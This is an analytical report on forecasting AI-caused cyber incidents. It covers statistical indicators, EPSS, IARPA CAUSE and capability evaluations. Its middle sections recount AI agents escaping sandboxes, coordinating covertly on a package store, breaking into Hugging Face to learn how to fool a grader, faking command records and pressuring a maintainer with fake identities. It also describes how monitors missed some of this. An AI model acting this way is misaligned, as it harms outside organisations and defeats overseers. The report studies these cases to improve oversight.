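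In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's head of data science, hypothesized that attackers who expect to have a new exploit soon need an up-to-date list of machines to use it on. They would fire old exploits at the whole internet and use the responses to see who runs the product, partly because defenders ignore attacks on flaws they patched years ago. Rudis described the pattern itself as a correlation.

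The 80% means little without knowing how often those products get a new CVE in any six weeks, spike or no spike. For a large vendor the answer can be "practically always". Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, counted 5,766 CVEs for Cisco up to the end of 2022. Spread over the 24 years since the catalogue began, that is about 28 every six weeks. A full moon would predict a Cisco CVE equally well. GreyNoise matched spikes to particular technologies rather than whole vendors, so its chance rate was lower, but a product doesn't need many CVEs before chance alone can account for the result. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the figures are:

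| New CVEs a year for the product | Chance of at least one in any six weeks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 14 | 80% |
| 30 | 97% |

So a spike would be quite informative for a product with two CVEs a year but useless for one with 14. GreyNoise's two percentages are also close to what a steady rate would produce. If half of all three-week periods contain a new CVE, then at a steady rate three-quarters of six-week periods do, because the chance of none in six weeks is a half times a half. GreyNoise found 80% for the six weeks after a spike. The normal rate may still have been much lower than the rate after a spike, but these two figures don't show that disclosures cluster soon after a spike.

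The choice of products also makes the hit rate harder to interpret. Rudis said that GreyNoise excluded makers such as D-Link and Linksys because attackers probe their devices constantly or they have too many CVEs for any pattern to stand out. This is sensible when looking for a signal, and it probably lowered the chance rate. But in GreyNoise (2025), the pattern appeared only in a subset of products from eight vendors, and a hit rate measured on the products where a pattern appeared will tend to be too high. The roughly 200 spikes involve fewer than 30 CVEs, so a single disclosure could make several spikes count as successes. The company left its graph of the misses out of the report because, Rudis said, it was more complex.

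The second study, published in April 2026, dealt with some of this. It covered 18 vendors over 103 days and flagged days when traffic aimed at a vendor rose far above its normal level (GreyNoise, 2026). GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* reports that 68 of 104 surges (65%) came before a CVE from the same vendor, with a median lead time of 11 days. The share was 80% the year before. Some of the fall may be due to timing, since any surge after 9 March had less than six weeks to be followed by a CVE before the report came out on 20 April.

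This time GreyNoise also compared the surges with chance. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* reports that a CVE followed about half of them within three weeks, "36% more than would normally occur by chance". The natural reading is a relative increase, in which case a surge raises the chance of a disclosure from about 37% to 50% and would be only a mild hint. If the figure means 36 percentage points, the chance rises from 14% to 50%, which would make a surge a useful warning.

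Cybersecurity Dive reports that a disclosure followed 57% of the 42 scanning surges and 42% of the 12 surges in attempts to run code remotely, though 12 cases are too few to conclude much from the difference. CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* reports that a rise in the number of attacking addresses was not by itself a reason to expect a disclosure. It also gives the median warning as nine days rather than 11. Warning times varied widely. One serious Cisco flaw had eight surges before it, the first 39 days ahead, while a Fortinet flaw had one day of warning.

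GreyNoise sells this signal in a product called *Early Warning of Upcoming CVE Disclosures*, and it also chose the vendors, the threshold for a surge and the length of the window. The 2026 report does describe its findings as hypotheses worth investigating, not validated detection logic. An outsider could resolve much of the doubt by fixing those choices in advance and running the test on the next year's data.

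Even a perfect forecast of disclosures would not forecast attacks. Jacobs and colleagues found signs of exploitation for only 6.4% of the CVEs published by the end of 2022. The share is presumably higher for flaws that attackers were already hunting for, but most of those flaws still don't lead to a large incident. A surge is mainly a sign of exposure, which a defender can use to identify a product that may soon need an urgent patch.

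### How far one sign should move a probability

Suppose a large incident begins in 2% of months, and a warning sign appears before 80% of incidents but also in 20% of months without an incident. Over 1,000 months, the sign would precede 16 of the 20 incidents and also appear in 196 of the 980 months without one. An incident would therefore follow in 16 of the 212 months with the sign, or about 7.5%. When the sign is absent, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

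As a formula, with *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

P(incident, given the sign) = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same result. The ratio here is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, so odds of 2 to 98 become 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5%. A sign that quadruples the odds is good by the standards of this field, but an incident would still be unlikely in any month when it appeared.

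| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Probability after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 2% | 40% | 20% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 2% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The result more than triples if the sign's false alarm rate falls to 5%, but barely rises if the sign catches every incident. A sign that catches only 40% of incidents with a 5% false alarm rate is more useful than one that catches them all but often gives false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson reached the same conclusion about alarms inside computer networks, where the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance.

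The false alarm rate is also the number that existing studies estimate least precisely. US-CERT's alerts matched 28% of the attacks that Emeksiz and colleagues studied, but the study's 12 null cases are too few to show whether the alerts are a nearly useless sign or an excellent one. If the true false alarm rate is 22%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with those cases, an alert raises a 2% probability of an attack to 2.5%. If the rate is 2%, the same alert raises that probability to 22%.

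A monitoring body that watches a sign for 12 quiet months and sees no false alarm can't yet be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%. That would take 59 quiet periods in a row without an alarm, which is almost five years of monthly readings or a little over a year of weekly ones. Weekly readings shorten the wait only if each week brings new information. A gang that is active this week will probably be active next week too, so counting it twice adds little information.

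### Two earlier attempts at prediction

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called CAUSE to forecast cyberattacks significantly earlier than existing methods could. Research ran from 2016 to March 2019. Four contractor teams built systems that searched social media, hacker forums and other public data, then issued warnings without a human choosing or editing them. Each warning gave a time, a probability and details such as the type of attack and the target.

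The scoring rules in IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) are still a good model. One rule scored the stated probability as 1 − (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Another gave partial credit for getting the attacker, target, type and time right. The target for recall, the share of real events that teams warned about, was to rise from 50% to 80%. The target for the share of warnings that proved false was to fall from under 50% to under 10%. This share is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. The sign in the worked example has a false alarm rate of 20%, but 92% of its warnings are false.

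The rules distinguished two kinds of lead time. In IARPA's made-up example, an attack happens on 4 August and the victim reports it on 10 August. A warning issued on 6 August has four days of "lead time", which is counted to the report, but no "utility time", because the attack is already over. This late warning also gets the best scores for probability and detail. Anyone who quotes a lead time should say which event ends it.

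When events are rare, the probability score can be almost the same for a forecaster who uses good evidence and one who uses none. If the base rate is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% every month without looking at any evidence averages 0.980 out of 1, while one who makes perfect use of the sign from the worked example averages 0.981. A high score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of a forecaster who always repeats the base rate.

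One CAUSE team, Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, did publish such a comparison in *DARKMENTION* (2018). They looked for rules linking mentions of software flaws on hacker sites to attacks a set number of days later. They tested the rules on records from a defence company and a financial company, against a baseline that issued random warnings at the historical rate. They report average gains of about 45% for one company and 57% for the other on a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that come true).

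The individual results are more mixed. The system did worse than random warnings in three of the 17 comparisons and had lower precision in eight. In August 2017 it issued 45 warnings of malware on the defence company's computers, of which nine were right, and 18 such events occurred. Much of its advantage came from catching more events, sometimes by warning more often. Most of the events were small, such as a malicious email that security software had caught. IARPA (2015) had told bidders that it would not weight scores by the severity of an attack.

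Severe attacks are probably harder to predict. In *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) took daily counts of malicious email at two organisations and removed messages step by step, as security filters would. As they removed more messages, the series became less regular and forecasting errors grew, although one of their four measures moved the other way at one organisation. Large incidents are the few attempts that succeed, so their timing depends on the defences as well as the attackers.

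CAUSE's manager, Rob Rahmer, told Daly (2019) that the social media signals had shown promise but were individually weak. He said security teams had recorded incidents subjectively, which made it hard to establish what had happened. Forecasting from public data can work better for protests, which are frequent and public, and whose organisers have to tell people where to go. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes a system from an earlier IARPA programme that forecast civil unrest. In its third year, 87% of its warnings were right, and during 2013 it made almost twice as many fully accurate forecasts as a base-rate model.

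The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, is a more lasting success. Each day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. The first version used 16 facts about each flaw and predicted exploitation over the following year. The third, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477, including whether exploit code is public and how often people mention the flaw on Twitter. It was trained on 6.4 million observations of exploitation attempts, some from GreyNoise's sensors.

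EPSS's developers measured its precision and recall at every possible cut-off and combined them into one number, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets a few hundredths at most. Version 3 scored 0.779, up from 0.429 for version 2. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further 23% improvement in the version released in June 2026. The organisation behind EPSS does not share its data, model or code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025), but anyone can download each day's scores and compare them with what attackers did next.

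EPSS avoids the problem with lists of signs because it scores every flaw that has a CVE number, including the great majority that nobody exploits, and these serve as controls. It is also trained on thousands of events. Nobody can train a similar system on large autonomous AI incidents, because only one clearly qualifies. EPSS also can't help directly with flaws that agents discover themselves, since those don't have a CVE number yet. In a watch for such incidents, it is mainly useful for showing which known flaws agents are likely to try next.

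### A checklist for admitting an indicator

A monitoring body can put any plausible sign on a trial list and start measuring it, since that is the only way to accumulate quiet periods. Before the sign changes a published probability, it should pass these tests:

1. Someone has written down what counts as the sign, what event it should precede and within how many days, and did so before looking at the results.
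2. The body can take the same measurement in quiet weeks, with the same instruments. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, cites about 12,000 exploited flaws every month, roughly as many as version 3's data contained for six and a half years. Much of that jump probably comes from better data collection.
3. Someone has counted the times the sign appeared and nothing followed. If there were none, the number of quiet periods shows how high the false alarm rate could still be.
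4. The sign does better than the base rate, or than periods picked at random. GreyNoise's 2025 figures don't show this, and its 2026 figures show it by an unclear margin.
5. It has worked on events that nobody used to choose it.
6. Its lead time ends when the attack begins, and is long enough for a particular person to do a particular thing.
7. Someone other than the seller of the data has repeated the result.

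## Warning signs inside AI laboratories before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network. The break-in reached one company's platform, far short of the 100 organisations in the working definition. But OpenAI later published a dated account of the weeks before it, including some of what its staff saw and decided, so readers can trace how smaller oversteps inside a laboratory became a serious intrusion.

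### From the first attempt to the break-in

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not access. After a long search for a workaround, it attacked Artifactory to try to get online. The attack failed but left a stray file in Artifactory. This was 64 days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, the end date used for lead times here. OpenAI's list of key events includes an earlier file, from 20 April, but gives no details of how it got there.

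On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein file. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. On 13 May other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without exploiting anything. The same day, an agent with permitted web access looked for the file on Hugging Face, using a stranger's access token that had leaked onto the internet.

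On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, agents got online through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. Agents in a separate run found six leaked Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a relay there that could reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion. For a defender it was still a rehearsal, in the same sense as Mirai's attack on Krebs, because the agents used a similar method against the same company.

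OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed part of this activity, namely an agent using the message board in late May and cases of forbidden internet access. It does not explain what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, 14 days before the break-in, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

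This was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion, and the responders diagnosed the problem correctly. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. One plausible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so a network scan can look like a sign that the test is working.

Agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure on 5 July found an administrator account that no employee had created and other signs that agents had taken control of the system. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and built a fresh copy. This also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

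Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got back online through a different flaw, and that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July they took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud company. On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The first data left Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there.

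| Date | Sign | Days to 11 July | Who knew at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | failed attempt to get online | 64 | nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | none |
| 12–13 May | agents leave each other notes | 60–59 | nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | none |
| 26 May | agents get online | 46 | an internal team | not published |
| 27 June | alert about network scanning | 14 | on-call responders | let the run continue |
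| 5 July | administrator-level compromise found | 6 | leaders of the security response | repair and rebuild |
| 7 July | testing resumes | 4 | those who approved the restart | continue |

The lead times depend on treating the earlier use of strangers' tokens as a warning sign of the incident. A reader could reasonably count that use as the first incident, in which case the attempt on 8 May gave only five days' notice.

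Before SolarWinds, three organisations each saw one odd server, but nobody connected the sightings. In this case, the three groups that had some of the information all worked for the same company. The timing may have made it harder for them to share what they knew, since 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday of a US holiday weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to its agents, which had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, ten days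 after the intrusion began.

### Signs in the training and test records

OpenAI found other signs only when it reviewed its records after the incident. It used AI monitors to search millions of runs, covering both the models' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

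Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was rewarded for completing the task. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had also been trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. The warning signs from May and June were therefore probably also among the causes of the intrusion, and acting on them might have produced a better-behaved model.

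The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat during training, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A laboratory that only counted messages would have missed this rise.

These trends come from a training run that OpenAI examined because it led to the incident. The company has not published the same curves for runs that did not lead to one. If probing rises in every long training run, a rise would be little help in predicting which model will break into a system.

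ExploitGym's unsolved tasks gave a clearer indication of where trouble would start. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

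OpenAI could have listed the 198 tasks before it started the July runs. The list measures exposure, like a count of unpatched servers, but does not predict when an intrusion will happen. A laboratory could use it to decide which runs to watch most closely, or to remove the tasks that nobody can solve.

### What outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

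The agents moved quickly. The first runs that METR reviewed started at around 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before agents got back online. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours, so someone who reviewed the records once a day could have missed the whole change.

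METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a grader that they believed would check how they got each answer. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described them as looking for solutions to the test, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that they had found a universal way to produce the answers within four hours. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they could have just submitted them.

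METR's access had limits that matter for anyone looking for early signs:

- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. They saw only one agent's record from before 6 July.
- They could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved.
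- OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

METR's findings support the account of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed most of what happened in May and June, or who knew about it. OpenAI has an interest in how the account presents those months, though a company trying only to look good would probably have left out the decision of 27 June.

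### Would reasoning monitors have raised the alarm sooner?

OpenAI now runs AI monitors on its agents' reasoning during training and testing. The company claims that this system would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day would probably have been enough time to stop the agents. On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. The agents made detection easier by writing openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Many aimed to fake the record of their actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR reviewed contain faked commands. They showed no similar tendency to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read their reasoning had better evidence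 than one that saw only commands.

But OpenAI tuned the monitors in its retrospective review using what it had learned from this incident. If the current system benefits from that work, it should be expected to recognise the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one agent in 1,000. A test with 20,000 agents would then produce 20 false pages, and staff might soon start to assume that the next one is false too.

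Anthropic ran a similar check on three incidents of its own and found that its new reasoning monitors would have caught two but missed the one that worried the company most. In that case, the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done. The monitors Anthropic uses to block actions as they happen did reliably catch this behaviour.

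OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for July, but the warning it describes is much shorter than the 14 days that staff had after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's new rule for responders might make more difference. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the page is false. On 27 June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run.

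### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. It published the result on 30 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

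That search missed a group of runs that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

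The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done at Hugging Face. AISI was still giving agents open internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, but AISI didn't change its test in time.

| | Runs with unauthorised action | Runs examined | Per 1,000 runs | Time to discovery |
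|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | "tens of thousands" | at most about 35 | 8 days |
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.04 | up to about 3 months |
| AISI | 10 | 122 | 82 | 3 days |

The rate at AISI is almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review, but this ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the agents were relative to each other, because AISI counted failed attempts at deception and Anthropic counted successful access to outside systems. The mix of models and tasks also differed. Nine of the ten runs AISI counted involved Mythos 5, which took part in only 43 of the 122 runs.

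The choice of denominator can change the rate just as much. Anthropic's first review works out to about one bad run in 23,500, while its final count of seven in 481 million transcripts works out to about one in 69 million. Both figures are correct, but an outsider would learn little from either without knowing what kinds of runs the company had included.

### What METR had foreseen

In May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other notes, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Its staff had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming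 months.

It also described the behaviour that led to the July intrusion. Agents routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR had not seen them take extreme steps to gain lasting power. This is consistent with what happened in July, when the agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if a company made a serious effort to shut it down. This held up on 19 and 20 July, when OpenAI began looking and found the agents within about a day. But the finding gives little reassurance about the period before that, because nobody was actively investigating for most of it, and the investigation on 27 June ended with the run continuing.

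As a forecast, the report identified the right companies and kind of behaviour, but METR's summary gives no probability and doesn't mention an attack on another company. Readers at Hugging Face would have had little reason to prepare for the July intrusion, while those at OpenAI had good reason to ask whether any agents were already working together without permission. An internal team could have answered that before the end of May.

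### The objection that the tests were faulty

A reasonable objection is that all these incidents happened in badly built tests with the normal protections switched off, so they reveal little about AI agents in general use. OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment supplied by an outside firm. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

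The faults don't fully explain the agents' behavior. A faulty prompt misled some of AISI's agents into believing they could solve the task only by going out of bounds, but others went out of bounds even when they had the instructions to solve it properly. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures because its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

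Faulty tasks are also a normal part of building these models. OpenAI writes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended. Laboratories deliberately switch off protections to learn what a model could do for someone who had removed them. A large incident caused by an agent with a legitimate job may well start under these conditions.

The objection is strongest against using test incidents to estimate how often agents will misbehave for ordinary customers. Someone forecasting incidents at laboratories has to include the faulty tests, and estimate how often a laboratory's mistake will coincide with an agent ready to exploit it.

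### Four candidate indicators

The events at OpenAI suggest four things that a laboratory could measure every week. These measures can be tried on six incidents, one from OpenAI, one from AISI and four from Anthropic. This tests only whether the signs were present in known incidents. It can't show how often they would raise false alarms, because nobody has published how often the same signs appear in weeks without an incident.

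**Boundary probing** is the share of runs in which an agent tries to get access that nobody gave it. It appeared at OpenAI at least 64 days before the intrusion. But in the other five incidents, the agents already had internet access, on purpose at AISI and by mistake at Anthropic, so they didn't have to escape the sandbox. A laboratory that counted only escape attempts could have missed all five. The measure should also cover agents that go beyond their task on a network they are allowed to use.

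**Unplanned communication between agents** appeared at OpenAI and AISI, where one agent left public notes that later ones found and used. In Anthropic's four incidents, each agent worked alone, so watching for this sign would have missed most of the break-ins. It may be more useful as a warning of a large break-in, because the message board let hundreds of agents join an attack that a few had started. Messages also need to be counted by severity, because OpenAI's overall rate hardly changed.

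**Unexplained outages** preceded only OpenAI's incident, by seven days. Systems fail for many ordinary reasons, so the false alarm rate is surely high. But after each outage, someone can easily check whether agents were using the system heavily and what they were doing there.

**Near misses per thousand runs** would measure how often agents overstep but do little or no harm. Laboratories already have many such cases to count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. The list of 44 can't show whether the problem is growing, because it doesn't include the number of runs that produced them.

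Giving each new model the same test is the simplest way to get comparable rates. Anthropic came close to this when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave differently on a real network.

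The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. If a company replaced a model that oversteps in 80% of such situations with one that oversteps in 30%, it would have as many oversteps as before once there were 2.7 times as many of those situations. A monitoring body therefore needs the number of runs as well as the rate.

OpenAI is best placed to publish false alarm rates, because it has already searched millions of its own runs. The lead times of 64, 46 and 14 days come from a single case, and forecasters can't turn them into a likelihood ratio until a laboratory publishes those rates.

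## Reading cyber capability evaluations as an indicator

AI companies and governments test most major new models for hacking skill and publish many of the scores. In these tests, called cyber capability evaluations, a model tries to attack practice systems and testers record how far it gets. Testers can repeat them even when no real incidents are occurring, so they provide a more regular public record than most candidate indicators. Scores have risen very quickly since 2025, but it is less clear how much a higher score should change an estimate of when the next large incident will happen.

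### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A cyber time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute calculates it, using self-contained problems in which the model must find and exploit a weakness:

1. AISI assigns each problem a length. It timed human experts on more than a third of the problems and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
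2. Each model attempts the problems. It can use at most 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on each one.
3. Models tend to succeed less often on longer problems. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The steepness of the curve gives the doubling time.

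Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would therefore expect it to solve four in five problems that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the test. The model itself might take more or less time. Its 50% horizon would be longer because the required success rate is lower, so comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would be misleading.

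AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. The two estimates seem to cover different periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes horizons growing from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, at 50% success, and treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so it probably leaves out some slower years. It doesn't depend much on any one model, since removing any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for general software work, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

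In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond both trends. The test had only six problems of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To find where a model's success rate drops below 80%, AISI needs problems that the model sometimes fails, and almost none were left. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

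### A forecast that was more than a year late

Suppose someone had used Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes to forecast when models would reach eight hours, a full working day. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months each, those doublings would take 23 months, until August 2027. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months per doubling gives 20 to 25 months. A forecaster in late 2025 would have had only the eight-month estimate of the doubling time, which gives 39 months, or roughly the end of 2028.

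By AISI's test, a model got there in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

The forecast started from too low a number, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time. That can explain only part of the error. To reach eight hours by April 2026 at one doubling every 4.7 months, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of almost three hours. AISI's 50% horizon for mid-2025 was only "over an hour", and a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon.

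AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The range of 20 to 25 months above accounts only for the choice of models, not for the possibility that the trend changes, so a forecaster who uses the curve should give a much wider range.

### From planted weaknesses to a network with no known way in

Short problems leave out much of what makes a break-in difficult, such as carrying out a plan over many steps. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, the defences are weak, and the designers planted a route for it to find.

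No model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones before April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI soon tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

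Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of an improvement. Since both versions had the same name, a monitoring body that counted only new releases would have missed the improvement.

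AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, failed every time.

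A range can go from unsolved to solved this abruptly even if models improve gradually. If an attack has 20 steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack in 12% of runs, and one that gets each right 99% of the time would complete it in 82%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, the average number of steps that models complete should give earlier warning than the number of completed attacks, and AISI records both.

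Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The result is better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of how well they can get in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same access, in which case the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better.

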